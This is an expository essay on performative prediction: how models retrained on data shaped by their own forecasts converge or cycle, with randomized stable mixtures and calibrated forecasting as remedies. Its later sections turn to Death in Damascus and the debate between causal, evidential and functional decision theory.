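Hardt applies the same idea to language models trained partly on text from earlier models, with human-written text as the stable signal. Suppose a share λ of each new training set comes from the latest model and the rest is fresh human text. If each model learns the distribution of its training data perfectly, the difference between its next-word probabilities and those of human text is multiplied by λ each round. With 10% human text, the feedback slope is only 0.9, so the difference shrinks by a tenth each round and no penalty is needed.

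The share of human text can even shrink over time, as long as the sum of the shares over all rounds is infinite. For example, a share of 1/t in round t is enough, but 1/t² is not. With no human text, the model stays where it is, so its initial errors remain.

Keeping all old text in the training set slows the correction, just as pooling slows the forecast with b = 0.9. If 10% of the text added in each round is human, the difference after t rounds shrinks roughly like t to the power −0.1, so reducing it to a tenth takes billions of rounds, compared with 22 when old text is not kept.

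These results leave out sampling error, which is a large part of the concern about training on generated text. A real model is trained on a finite sample that may not include rare phrases, and later models can lose them. Hardt's analysis shows that feedback alone doesn't necessarily cause a collapse, but it doesn't show how much human text a real training run needs to avoid one.

### Equilibria that a penalty removes

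A developer could try to bring ρ below 1 in every problem by increasing the penalty, which raises the strong convexity γ, but Anagnostides and colleagues object that this can be "destructive, potentially eliminating the meaningful equilibria". A larger penalty would also not avoid their hardness result, because the penalized problem can have different stable points from the original.

For example, suppose backers fund a project if a website gives it at least a 50% chance of success, and the project succeeds if funded and fails otherwise. Without a penalty, forecasts of 0 and 1 are both stable. With a penalty of d = 1.5, the refit after a success is 1/2.5 = 0.4, so backers stay away, the project fails, and the next forecast is 0. The penalty has removed the equilibrium in which the project succeeds. Losing an equilibrium is not always harmful, though. In the earlier bank example, the same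 penalty would benefit depositors by removing the equilibrium in which the bank fails.

### Responses that jump

None of these remedies creates a stable point in the bridge example, where drivers' behaviour jumps at a forecast of ½. Partial updates with k = 0.1 bring the forecasts into a band between 0.45 and 0.55, where they keep crossing ½. These updates keep the loss near ¼ instead of 1, but each refit on the latest data still gives 0 or 1.

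A penalty of d = 1.5 stops the movement, and the forecast settles at 0.4. The bridge then jams every day, and refitting with the penalty gives 0.4 again. Without the penalty, the best fit to those data would be 1, so 0.4 is not a stable point of the original problem. Its loss is 0.36, higher than the 0.25 at the optimum.

Pooling all past rounds gives forecasts that begin 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43 and approach ½. The bridge keeps alternating between jammed and clear, although a developer who looked only at the forecasts would conclude that retraining had converged. A forecast of ½ is the best fit to the whole pool, in which the bridge jams about half the time, but not to the data from any single round. The average loss approaches that of the best fixed forecast, as it should for an algorithm that Farina and Perdomo classify as no-regret.

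## Randomizing over several models

Slower updates and pooled data bring the bridge forecast close to 50%, but the bridge keeps alternating between jammed and clear because no single forecast is stable. The developer could instead toss a coin each day to decide whether to publish 49% or 51%. The bridge would then jam on about half of all days, and no fixed forecast would have done much better over the same days. In February 2026, Farina and Perdomo proved that developers can get as close as they like to this kind of stability however abruptly people react, provided the loss is convex in the model's parameters.

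### Stable mixtures

A *mixture* μ is a probability distribution over models. The developer draws a model θ from μ and deploys it. People react to the model drawn and not to μ, so the new records come from D(θ). (Decision theorists call a choice made by such a draw a mixed act.) After many draws, the developer pools the records and asks whether one alternative model θ′, used throughout, would have had a lower loss on them. The mixture is τ-stable if, for every θ′,

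average over θ drawn from μ of [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ′, D(θ))] ≤ τ.

The mixture's *stability gap* is the largest value of the left-hand side over all θ′. If μ always yields the same model, the inequality reduces to the earlier definition of a τ-stable model.

### Tossing a coin for the bridge

The bridge jams whenever the forecast is below ½, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1. A mixture that picks between those two forecasts by a fair coin toss is far from stable, because its average loss is 1, while a constant forecast of ½ would have had a loss of ¼ on the same days.

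A coin toss between ½ − a and ½ + a works better. The lower forecast fills the bridge and the higher one clears it, so the forecast misses by ½ + a either way. The average loss is (½ + a)², or ¼ + a + a². The best constant forecast is still ½, with a loss of ¼, so the stability gap is a + a².

| Forecasts, equally likely | Average loss | Loss of the best fixed forecast | Stability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
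| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 0.49 and 0.51 | 0.2601 | 0.25 | 0.0101 |
| 0.499 and 0.501 | 0.2510 | 0.25 | 0.0010 |

No mixture makes the gap exactly zero. Every forecast misses by at least ½, so the average loss is at least ¼, and it equals ¼ only if the developer always publishes ½. If the bridge jams on a share p of days, the best fixed forecast is p, with a loss of p(1 − p), which is at most ¼ and equals ¼ only if p is ½. The gap could therefore be zero only if the developer published ½ every day and the bridge jammed on half of the days, which is impossible because a forecast of ½ always keeps the bridge clear.

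Randomizing thus makes the bridge stable to within any tolerance above zero, but not exactly stable. Farina and Perdomo prove the same result for a linear loss whose outcome jumps from −1 to 1. The distinction hardly matters in practice, since a developer working from samples could not detect a small enough gap.

### Why a stable mixture exists

The existence proof treats stability as a game in which the developer chooses a mixture of models and a critic chooses an alternative model θ′. The critic's score is the average amount by which θ′ would have beaten the developer's models on the data those models produced.

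If the critic has to announce θ′ first, the developer can deploy θ′ itself, and the score is zero because the two models are the same. Stability is more demanding, because the developer has to choose first and still keep the critic's score low. By the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 and Maurice Sion generalized in 1958, the developer can do as well choosing first as choosing second under certain conditions, apart from an arbitrarily small amount. So for every τ above zero there is a mixture with a gap below τ.

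One condition of the proof is that the score must be linear in the developer's probabilities. This always holds because each model comes with its own data, so the score against a mixture is the weighted average of the scores against its models. A jump in drivers' behaviour changes the scores against particular forecasts, but not how they are averaged. The proof therefore needs no limit on sensitivity and allows any discontinuity.

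If the critic moves first and announces a random alternative, such as 0 or 1 with equal probability, the developer still needs a reply that keeps the score at or below zero. When the loss is convex in the parameters, the developer can deploy the average of the critic's alternatives, which is ½ in this example, because its loss on any data is no higher than the alternatives' average loss.

Without convexity this reply can fail. In Farina and Perdomo's counterexample, models range from 0 to 1, deploying θ produces the data value z = θ, and the loss is 1 − (z − θ)². Every model has a loss of 1 on its own data, the highest possible. If the developer deploys ½, the alternatives 0 and 1 each have a loss of only ¾, so the critic scores ¼. If the developer deploys any other model, a critic who picks 0 or 1 at random scores even higher on average. Every mixture therefore has a gap of at least ¼, even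 though the data change smoothly with the deployed model.

Like the existence theorem for single models, this one requires the set of models to be closed, bounded and convex. It therefore doesn't apply to a developer who has only two models to choose from, or to most neural networks.

### Building a mixture with a no-regret algorithm

The minimax theorem shows that a stable mixture exists but not how to find it. Farina and Perdomo's February paper builds one from any no-regret algorithm:

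1. In round t, the algorithm picks a model θₜ by a fixed rule from the records of earlier rounds, and the developer deploys it.
2. The developer collects a record zₜ from D(θₜ) and passes it to the algorithm.
3. After T rounds, the developer stops learning and from then on draws at random from θ₁ to θ_T, each with probability 1/T.

An algorithm's *regret* is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed model in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm keeps its regret below some bound, Regret(T), that grows more slowly than T. The bound holds even if an opponent sees θₜ before choosing the next record. People who react to a deployed model can do no more harm than such an opponent, so the deployed models' average loss on the T records collected is at most Regret(T)/T above that of any single fixed model.

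Stability concerns the whole distributions D(θₜ), but the algorithm received only one record, zₜ, from each. Fix an alternative θ′ and call the loss of θₜ minus the loss of θ′ the excess loss in round t. Let Vₜ be the expected excess loss on D(θₜ) minus the excess loss on zₜ. The past rounds determine θₜ before the developer collects zₜ, so Vₜ has an average of zero given everything that happened before, which makes the sequence a martingale difference sequence. The V terms therefore add nothing on average, and the expected gap is at most Regret(T)/T.

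Known regret bounds now give the rates in the table, where G is the steepest slope of the loss, W is the largest distance between any two permitted models, and the logarithms are natural.

| Loss | Algorithm | Gap after T deployments is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | Gradient descent with shrinking steps | 1.5GW/√T |
| γ-strongly convex | Gradient descent, or refitting on all past data | G²(1 + log T)/(2γT) |
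| Squared or logistic loss with d parameters | Online Newton step, which also uses curvature | a constant times d·log(T)/T |

For squared loss on the bridge, G and γ are both 2 and W is 1. The bound for strongly convex losses is then (1 + log T)/T, which guarantees a gap of 0.01 after 764 deployments. The bound for convex losses guarantees the same gap only after 90,000 deployments.

These rates don't depend on ε or ρ, so they hold even for ρ = 100 and for the bridge, where no finite ρ exists. By contrast, finding a single stable model is PPAD-hard in general once ρ exceeds 1. However, the rates describe an average over all possible runs. For a single run, Farina and Perdomo prove a guarantee that holds with high probability, but it contains an extra term that shrinks only like 1/√T. They leave open whether this term can shrink faster.

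### Pooled retraining on the bridge

Refitting on all past data is a no-regret algorithm when the loss is strongly convex, so a developer who pools the bridge data from all past rounds is already building a stable mixture. The first two forecasts are 0 and 1, and each later forecast is the share of past rounds in which the bridge was jammed.

| Round | Forecast | Bridge | Jammed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
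| 3 | 1/2 | clear | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | 1/3 | jammed | 2 of 4 |
| 5 | 1/2 | clear | 2 of 5 |
| 6 | 2/5 | jammed | 3 of 6 |
| 7 | 1/2 | clear | 3 of 7 |
| 8 | 3/7 | jammed | 4 of 8 |

In odd rounds from the third on, the forecast is exactly ½. In even rounds from the fourth on, it is ½ − 1/(2(t − 1)). Farina and Perdomo's printed formula puts the shortfall from ½ in the odd rounds, which appears to be a slip, because an odd round follows an even number of earlier rounds, exactly half of which were jammed.

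An equal mixture of the first eight forecasts has a gap of 0.235, mostly because of the two bad forecasts at the start. After 100 rounds the gap is 0.025, and after about 280 it is below 0.01, well before the 764 rounds in the guarantee. The average loss approaches ¼, the loss of the performative optimum. The developer has to keep drawing from the whole list, because the latest forecast alone always has a gap of at least ¼.

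The same argument covers several learners whose models affect each other's data. Farina and Perdomo recount an earlier guarantee that retraining converges, which required the sum of the squares of the learners' ρ values to be below 1. Six learners with a ρ of 0.4 meet this condition, but seven do not. The no-regret guarantee has no such limit. If each learner has low regret, drawing one of the past rounds at random and using every learner's model from that round gives a stable mixture. But all the learners would have to draw the same round at the same time, and rival hedge funds or navigation apps would have little reason to coordinate.

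People may also react to the whole history of models, as listeners do when years of recommendations shape their taste in music. Farina and Perdomo show that a no-regret algorithm still does almost as well as the best fixed model on the data that arrive. But this guarantee covers the models in the order the developer deployed them. Drawing one of these models at random later would create a different history and perhaps different data.

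### Fewer deployments

A no-regret algorithm may need thousands of deployments. In September 2026 Farina and Perdomo reduced the number to about d·log(1/τ) for a model with d parameters, again without assuming anything about how people react. Their method gradually rules out the alternatives that a critic could propose.

The developer deploys a model θ near the middle of the remaining region and estimates the gradient of the loss on the resulting data. Because the loss is convex, no model on the side the gradient points toward can have a lower loss than θ on those data, so the developer discards that side and repeats the process on the rest. Once the remaining region is small enough, for every alternative model there is at least one deployed model that it improves on by no more than a small margin, measured on the data from that deployment. The minimax theorem then guarantees that some weighting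 of this short list of deployed models is τ-stable. The developer can compute the weights from the recorded gradients without further deployments.

The ellipsoid search for a single stable model also discards part of the region in each round, but when ρ is above 1 it may discard the stable point. Randomizing over several models avoids this problem because it does not require a single stable model to exist. Each model it discards has already failed to beat one of the deployed models, and the developer can still give weight to deployed models on either side of a cut.

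In the bridge example, the developer first deploys a forecast of ½. The bridge stays clear, so the developer discards every forecast above ½. The next forecast, ¼, jams the bridge, which rules out every forecast below ¼. The next four are 3/8, 7/16, 15/32 and 31/64, and the bridge jams each time. After six deployments, a coin toss between ½ and 31/64 has a gap of 0.008, while pooled retraining took about 280 rounds to get below 0.01.

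This method reduces the number of deployments more than the amount of data. Each deployment has to produce enough records to estimate the gradient accurately, and the number of records needed grows like 1/τ², or like 1/τ if the loss is strongly convex.

Farina and Perdomo also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when τ is below about 1/d. They construct a population whose reaction to θ reveals only the value and gradient of a hidden convex function at θ. The function's value at the mean of any τ-stable mixture is then within τ of its minimum. Finding such a point is known to take on the order of d·log(1/τ) queries, so finding a stable mixture takes at least as many deployments.

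With 20 parameters and τ = 0.01, d·log(1/τ) is about 92. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, the new method therefore needs about 92 deployments, or two and a half years at 36 a year. Finding a single stable model can require a number of deployments that grows exponentially with d. Gradient descent needs fewer deployments than the new method for very large models and a coarse tolerance, because its rate does not depend directly on d. With a million parameters and the same τ, d·log(1/τ) is about 4.6 million, while gradient descent's 1/τ² is 10,000.

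### Replacing a mixture with its mean

A developer who would rather deploy one model cannot always use the average of the models in the mixture. In the bridge example, the average of ½ − a and ½ + a is ½, which always keeps the bridge clear and so has a gap of ¼ however small a is. All other single forecasts have larger gaps.

With weaker feedback, averaging can work. Farina and Perdomo prove that if ρ is at most 1, the mean of a suitable τ-stable mixture is itself a τ-stable model. A suitable mixture has to satisfy a stronger condition, which they call EVI-stability, after the *expected variational inequality* that defines it. For every alternative θ′,

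average over θ drawn from μ of [gradient of Risk at θ on D(θ)] · (θ − θ′) ≤ τ.

This replaces the loss with its tangent at the deployed model. A convex loss never falls below its tangents, so switching to θ′ can't lower the loss by more than it lowers the tangent. Every mixture that meets the condition is therefore also τ-stable. The method with few deployments produces such mixtures if each deployment yields enough records.

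Another of Farina and Perdomo's examples shows that ordinary stability is not enough. The outcome is two thirds of the forecast, and the loss is half the squared error, so ρ is 2/3. Retraining converges to a forecast of 0, which has zero loss. A mixture that forecasts 0 a quarter of the time and 1 the rest of the time produces outcomes of 0 and 2/3, with an average loss of 1/24. The best fixed forecast for these outcomes, ½, also has a loss of 1/24, so the mixture is exactly stable. But the mean forecast, ¾, produces an outcome of ½, so it is not stable.

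The mixture does as well as any fixed forecast because its forecasts are high when the outcomes are high. This correlation, which a fixed forecast can't have, offsets the mixture's errors. When feedback is weak (ρ below 1), EVI-stability rules such cases out. Farina and Perdomo's bound then forces the models in a suitable mixture closer together as τ shrinks, and at τ = 0 they are all the same model.

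Averaging also works at ρ = 1, where retraining can cycle forever, and the number of deployments doesn't rise as ρ approaches 1 from below. Unlike an earlier method for ρ = 1, which assumed exact refits, averaging works from samples. On the bridge, the coin toss between ½ − a and ½ + a meets the stronger condition to within a + 2a², so this mixture is suitable. Averaging fails there only because drivers' behaviour jumps.

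### Randomized weather forecasts

A very similar example led forecasting theorists to randomization. A weather forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% forecast, and likewise for every other forecast. Suppose that it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%, which is the bridge example with rain in place of traffic. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, use this rule to show that no deterministic forecaster can be calibrated on every possible sequence of weather. Philip Dawid and David Oakes made the original arguments in the 1980s, and *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) extends Oakes's.

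Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra found that a forecaster who draws each forecast at random can guarantee calibration whatever the weather turns out to be. Hart (2022) recounts in *Calibrated Forecasts* that they wrote up the result in 1991 but published it only in 1998, after several journals had rejected it on the grounds that it "cannot be true".

Hart's own proof, from 1995, has the same structure as the proof for stable mixtures. A forecaster who knew how an opponent was choosing the weather could announce the probability of rain each day. The minimax theorem then implies that a single random strategy works against all opponents. With forecasts spaced 10 percentage points apart, 1,000 days are enough to reduce the expected average error to 10 points. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022) notes that a later procedure by Foster randomizes only between two nearby forecasts.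 This is much like the coin toss between ½ − a and ½ + a.

Foster and Vohra's opponent may know the probabilities of the draw but has to choose the weather without seeing the result, whereas drivers see the published forecast before they choose a route. If the app tosses a coin to choose between forecasts of 49% and 51%, the bridge jams whenever the forecast is 49% and never when it is 51%. The forecasts are therefore not calibrated, even though the mixture is almost stable.

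Foster and Hart describe a weaker property, continuous calibration, which groups days with similar forecasts together. Days with forecasts of 49% and 51% count as roughly one group, with an average forecast of 50% and a jam on half the days. A forecaster can guarantee continuous calibration without randomizing, even if everyone sees each forecast in advance. Pooled retraining on the bridge illustrates this. Its forecasts are not random, but they alternate between ½ and slightly less, so together they match the share of jams.

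*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) applied these methods to performative prediction a year before the no-regret result. The developer draws a prediction p for each person from a distribution that depends on the features x. The outcome y may depend on p in any way, even discontinuously, but the features may not depend on p. A collection of tests c(x, p) determines how closely predictions must match outcomes, and the predictor passes if the average of c(x, p)·(y − p) is close to zero for every test. With a suitable online algorithm, the error shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of records.

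A predictor that passes these tests is also stable under squared loss when the tests include all the alternative models. But the tests can't be arbitrarily sharp. In the bridge example, no forecaster could pass both a test on forecasts below ½ and a test on the rest, because the outcomes always contradict the forecasts within each group. The February result of Farina and Perdomo also covers reactions in the features and any loss for which a no-regret algorithm exists.

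### Accuracy and treatment by lot

It is hard to find one fixed model that improves on a stable mixture, but after any particular draw it may be easy to find one that would have done better. The app's developer can see that the bridge jammed on every day with a forecast of 49%. Refitting on those days alone gives a forecast of 100%, which would clear the bridge and restart the cycle. The mixture therefore ends the cycle only if the developer keeps drawing from it and judges it on the pooled data.

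As with single models, stability doesn't guarantee a low loss. The exactly stable mixture of 0 and 1 has a loss of 1/24, although always forecasting 0 would have zero loss. Perdomo proves that a predictor can pass every bounded test and still have the highest possible performative risk, while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. In a simple case, an event happens with exactly the probability that the forecaster publishes. A forecaster who always publishes ½ is perfectly calibrated but has a loss of ¼, the worst possible. Always publishing 1 would make the event certain and reduce the loss to zero. Someone who saw only the forecasts of ½ and their outcomes would have no reason to suspect that the forecaster was influencing anything.

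Randomizing can also mean that people in the same position get different treatment. Farina and Perdomo discuss this for Wisconsin's dropout model, where a student's outcome depends on the prediction drawn for that student, while stability concerns the average over all students. In the earlier group of identical students, 77% graduate without help and 82% with it, and students get help if the model predicts less than 78.5%. A mixture that predicts just below this cutoff 30% of the time and just above it 70% of the time can be made as close to stable as the developer likes. The overall graduation rate is then 78.5%, which matches the predictions, but the 30% of students who get help are chosen at random.

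If the school doesn't have the resources to help everyone, a lottery may be a fair way to choose who gets help. The school could also estimate the effect of helping by comparing the students who got help with those who did not. Foster and Hart point out that when a forecast is so close to a decision boundary that either action seems about equally good, randomizing between the two is a way to learn what each one does while giving up little.

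However, the lottery would barely improve stability at this school. If the model predicted 78.5% for every student in the group, none would get help and 77% would graduate. The prediction would be off by 1.5 percentage points, which is a stability gap of about 0.0002 in squared loss. In the bridge example, the best single forecast has a gap of 0.25, so randomizing there removes a gap about a thousand times as large.

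## Death in Damascus and the instability of causal advice

Publishing a forecast that the bridge will jam keeps drivers away, which makes the opposite forecast correct. Similarly, in Death in Damascus, leaning towards one choice gives the agent a reason to prefer the other. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, quotes the story that Gibbard and Harper used. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death looks surprised and tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

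Gibbard and Harper turned the story into a decision problem by adding an appointment book. Weeks ago, Death wrote down a city based on a very reliable prediction of where the man would be, and the man dies only if he is in that city tomorrow. He can't change the entry now, but he knows that it is probably Damascus if he stays there and probably Aleppo if he leaves for Aleppo.

Causal decision theory judges an act by what it would bring about, holding fixed whatever the act can't influence, which here includes the entry in the book. Suppose survival is worth 10 and death 0, and let x be the man's credence, or degree of belief, that he will stay. If Death predicts perfectly, x is also his credence that the entry is Damascus. Staying saves him only if the entry is Aleppo, and leaving saves him only if it is Damascus, so the expected utilities are

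U(Damascus) = 10(1 − x) and U(Aleppo) = 10x.

If he is 60% sure he will stay, Damascus is worth 4 and Aleppo 6. As he starts to favour Aleppo, x falls, and once it is below ½, Damascus is worth more. Whichever way he leans, the other city looks better. This happens even if Death's predictions are imperfect, as long as they are better than chance. If they are right 90% of the time and the man is certain he will stay, Damascus is worth 1 and Aleppo 9.

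An act is *ratifiable* if it still looks best to the agent when he supposes he has chosen it. Whether the man supposes he has chosen to stay or to leave, that act is worth 0 and the other is worth 10, so neither is ratifiable.

A reliable predictor doesn't always make causal advice unstable. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that contains $1,000. The predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Whatever the opaque box contains, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more, so causal decision theory recommends taking both. An agent who becomes sure of taking both will expect the opaque box to be empty, but taking both still brings $1,000 more, so the choice is ratifiable.

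Evidential decision theory, the main rival to causal decision theory, evaluates an act by the outcome the agent should expect on learning that he has performed it. In Newcomb's problem, it recommends taking one box, because people who do so usually become millionaires. In Death in Damascus, it favors neither city, because the man should expect to die in whichever one he goes to.

### An argument from instability

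The complaint against causal decision theory rests on four premises:

1. A rational agent doesn't choose an act if he can foresee that another act will look better once he has chosen it.
2. If causal decision theory is the right way to compare acts, staying and leaving both have this flaw.
3. The man has no other options.
4. A rational agent always has at least one permissible option.

If causal decision theory were correct, the first three premises would leave the man without a rational choice, which the fourth rules out. The second premise follows from the utilities above, so a defender of the theory has to reject one of the others. Philosophers have rejected each of the three, by accepting foreseeable regret, adding the option of randomizing, or allowing that some problems have no rational solution.

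Even if the argument succeeds, the original story is a fairly weak counterexample. Both cities are equally bad, so causal decision theory can't recommend the worse one. Critics have therefore changed the story, or invented similar ones, so that one act seems clearly right but causal decision theory doesn't recommend it.

### Deliberating until neither city looks better

In 1982 the philosopher Brian Skyrms began to model such decisions as deliberation that takes time. *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated* (Solomon, 2025) describes the process as a loop. The agent calculates the expected utilities from his current credences, becomes more confident that he will do whatever looks best, revises his beliefs about the world to match, and calculates again. He reaches an equilibrium when all the acts he might still perform have the same expected utility. In Death in Damascus, this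 happens at x = ½, where both cities have an expected utility of 5.

Whether he gets there depends on how strongly he reacts. Suppose he changes his credence in proportion to the difference between the two expected utilities:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + k(1 − 2xₜ).

With k = ¼, a credence of 0.6 moves to 0.55, 0.525 and 0.5125, and approaches ½. With k = 1, it alternates forever between 0.4 and 0.6. Each round multiplies the distance from ½ by 1 − 2k, as in a partial update of a forecast with a feedback slope of −1. The man's credence therefore settles at ½ for any k between 0 and 1. Above 1, its swings grow until he alternates between certainty that he will stay and certainty that he will leave.

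*Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory* (Harper, 1986) describes one of Skyrms's rules, which has an index of caution, c. At x = 0.6, the man's overall expectation is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.8. Aleppo's expectation of 6 is higher by 1.2, so the rule multiplies x by c/(c + 1.2). With c = 10, his credence moves from 0.6 to 0.536 and then 0.516. With c = 2, it moves to 0.375 and then 0.649, and eventually oscillates between about 0.28 and 0.72.

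According to Harper, all of Skyrms's rules leave the man stuck at ½, but with these utilities this one does only if c is above 2.5. Armendt is more careful, noting that deliberation in continuous time converges to the equilibrium without oscillating, while deliberation in separate steps may oscillate unless the changes shrink over time.

### What an undecided agent should do

At the equilibrium, the man is evenly undecided, but he still has to be in one of the two cities tomorrow. Frank Arntzenius argues that an ideally rational person would have the equilibrium credences from the start, and that the step-by-step model only helps to show that they exist. Interpreters disagree about what Arntzenius thinks the man should then do. Armendt takes him to recommend a mixed act, in which the man stays or leaves with the equilibrium probabilities. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein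 (2017) take him to mean that causal decision theory settles only what the man should believe about his choice.

James Joyce, another defender of causal decision theory, starts from the premise that an agent should use all the relevant information he can get without giving anything up before deciding. In this problem the agent's inclinations are relevant because they are evidence of where Death is, so he should keep deliberating until he can learn nothing new from them. He may then pick either city without needing a reason to prefer it.

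Soares and Levinstein think the choice should match the equilibrium credences. If someone often faced such problems and each time had a credence of about 50% that they would stay, but actually stayed 90% of the time, those credences would be badly calibrated. This is a good argument about long-run frequencies, but it doesn't give the man a reason to toss a coin rather than simply choose on any one occasion.

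Armendt thinks the man can choose rationally without reaching an equilibrium. At every moment, causal decision theory endorses the act with the highest expected utility given his current beliefs. If he leans towards staying in Damascus, it endorses going to Aleppo, and if he then leans towards Aleppo, it endorses staying. The second endorsement doesn't show that the first was mistaken, because his evidence has changed. Deliberation also takes time, so it can be rational to act before reaching the equilibrium. Armendt's practical advice is to "just pick" once the pattern is clear, since further deliberation would only lead to a tie.

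Joyce and Armendt accept that the man will have reason to regret whatever he does, so they reject the first premise of the argument. Arntzenius counts foreseeable regret against a choice. Joyce and Armendt have the stronger case, at least if randomizing is impossible, because the man can't avoid regret by choosing differently.

But picking has a practical problem. Lu points out in *On Dicing with Death* that the man leaves the equilibrium as soon as he knows which city he is going to. If he picks Aleppo and reconsiders on the way, his beliefs will favour turning back, and after he turns they will favour Aleppo again. The advice works for a choice he can carry out at once, such as pressing a button, but on a long camel ride he also has to stop reconsidering.

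### Egan's counterexamples

In 2007 Andy Egan published several cases that he considered fatal to causal decision theory. One is Murder Lesion, which Soares and Levinstein present using Joyce's numbers. You are deciding whether to shoot a despot. In your population, 20% of people have a brain lesion that makes them more willing to shoot but spoils their aim. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30 and not shooting 0.

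Before you deliberate, your credence that you have the lesion is 0.2, so shooting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, and causal decision theory endorses it. But two thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so shooting is worth about −17 if you suppose that you will shoot. Egan argues that choosing an act you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome is irrational, and that a correct theory would not endorse it.

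Armendt replies that Egan combines advice based on your original beliefs with a judgment based on your later ones. Once you think you probably have the lesion, causal decision theory endorses not shooting. The intuition that you should hold your fire comes from stopping after one step of deliberation. At the next step, your inclination not to shoot is evidence that you don't have the lesion. Only 1 in 19 of those who hold their fire has it, so shooting is worth about 8 again. At the equilibrium, your credence that you have the lesion is 25% and your credence that you will shoot is about 32%.

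This reply shows that causal decision theory permits shooting but doesn't require it, which won't satisfy someone who is sure that shooting is irrational. The disagreement is smaller in another of Egan's cases, in which Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths but is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press it. In Solomon's version, dying is worth −1,000, a world without psychopaths 100, and doing nothing 0. Paul thinks there is a 90% chance that he is a psychopath if he presses the button and a 5% chance if he doesn't. At the equilibrium, he is about 95% confident that he won't press it.

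Solomon suggests that risk aversion may explain the remaining intuition. If Paul gives the worse outcome extra weight by squaring the probability of the better one, his equilibrium credence that he will press falls to zero. Risk aversion doesn't help in the original Death in Damascus, where both cities carry the same risk.

Egan's remedy was to evaluate each act using the beliefs about causes that you would have after choosing it. Fusco's *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* shows that, on Gibbard and Harper's account of conditionals, this makes causal decision theory agree with evidential decision theory. If you do shoot, then "if I shot, I would hit" is true exactly when you hit. So your credence in that conditional, given that you shoot, is the probability of hitting given that you shoot, which is what an evidential agent uses. The remedy would also recommend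 taking one box in Newcomb's problem, although Egan agrees with causal decision theory that you should take both.

### Paying to die in Aleppo

Soares and Levinstein consider an agent who values her life at $1,000 and would have to pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, when Death predicts her choice perfectly. If she is 90% sure that she will stay in Damascus, staying has an expected value of $100 and fleeing has an expected value of $899. The two are equal when her credence that she will stay is 0.5005. If she acts with those probabilities, she flees almost half of the time, and each time she flees she pays $1 and still dies.

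Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, raise the fare to $1,000. If the agent values her life at $1 million, her equilibrium probability of staying is again 0.5005, and she spends $499.50 on average without ever escaping. They think she should obviously stay. They object that a causal agent imagines a Death who predicts everything about her except the decision she is now making.

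An agent using functional decision theory asks what would happen if her decision procedure gave a different result. Death predicted her choice by running the same procedure, or a close copy. If the procedure resulted in fleeing, Death would be in Aleppo and she would lose both her life and $1,000. If it resulted in staying, she would lose only her life, so she stays. Under evidential decision theory she also stays, because fleeing is evidence that she will die $1,000 poorer.

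A causal decision theorist can reply that the entry is already in the book. If it is Damascus, paying the fare would save her life, and she cannot rule that out before choosing. But she knows that she will never turn out to have fled the city named in the book. Whether that knowledge should affect her choice is the same question that divides people over Newcomb's problem, so the case is unlikely to persuade anyone who takes both boxes.

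Soares and Levinstein separate this dispute from instability with another case, in which the agent can also climb Mount Olympus. Climbing is worth $500 to her if Death meets her there and −$1 if she survives. Going to either city is worth $1,000 if Death is elsewhere and nothing if Death is there. Both cities are therefore worth more than Olympus wherever Death is. An agent who reasons causally never climbs, dies in one of the cities and gets nothing, while a functional agent climbs and gets $500.

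Functional decision theory also has an unsolved problem. It needs an account of what would be true if a mathematical procedure gave a different result from the one it actually gives, and of how similar two procedures must be to count as copies. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that no complete account exists. The answer seems clear for a perfect copy, but an ordinary person who is good at guessing where the man will go may not be using anything like his decision procedure.

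### Mixed acts and two kinds of Death

Harper's solution is to let the man randomize. It treats the problem as a game between the man and Death, in which Death can foresee the man's probabilities but not the result of the draw. Death waits in Damascus if the man is more likely to stay and in Aleppo if he is more likely to leave. If the man tosses a fair coin, Death can only guess. The table compares this Death with one who also foresees the result.

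| The man's act | Value if Death foresees only the probabilities | Best alternative | Value if Death foresees the result | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Stays with probability 0.6 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Stays with probability 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

"Best alternative" is the highest expected utility of any other act, holding fixed the man's beliefs about Death on the supposition that he has chosen the act in the first column. The even mix is ratifiable and gives him a 50% chance of survival if Death foresees only the probabilities. If Death foresees the result, the man dies for certain when he uses the mix, and it isn't ratifiable either. He can't tell which city the coin will send him to, so he gives each entry a credence of ½, and going straight to either city seems to offer an even chance of survival.

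Harper restricts rational choice to ratifiable acts, including mixed ones. If a problem has none, he considers it pathological and accepts that causal decision theory makes no recommendation. He also thinks the man may not need a coin, because a person whose deliberation has left him with even credences, and who is then forced to choose, has in effect become a chance device.

An objection by Reed Richter led Harper to a case in which mixing does better than either pure act. You and a partner each choose between two options, and you expect your partner to choose as you do. You each get 10 if you both choose the first, lose 1,000 if you both choose the second, and get 100 if you choose differently. Richter thought the first option was clearly right, but it isn't ratifiable, because if your partner also chooses it, you would get 100 instead of 10 by switching.

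Harper's answer is to choose the first option with probability 0.924. If your partner uses the same probability and the two draws are independent, you get 16.8 on average, more than the 10 from always choosing the first option. But if the two draws always gave the same result, your average would be about −66. As in Damascus, the mixture helps only if the other party matches your probabilities but not the result of your draw.

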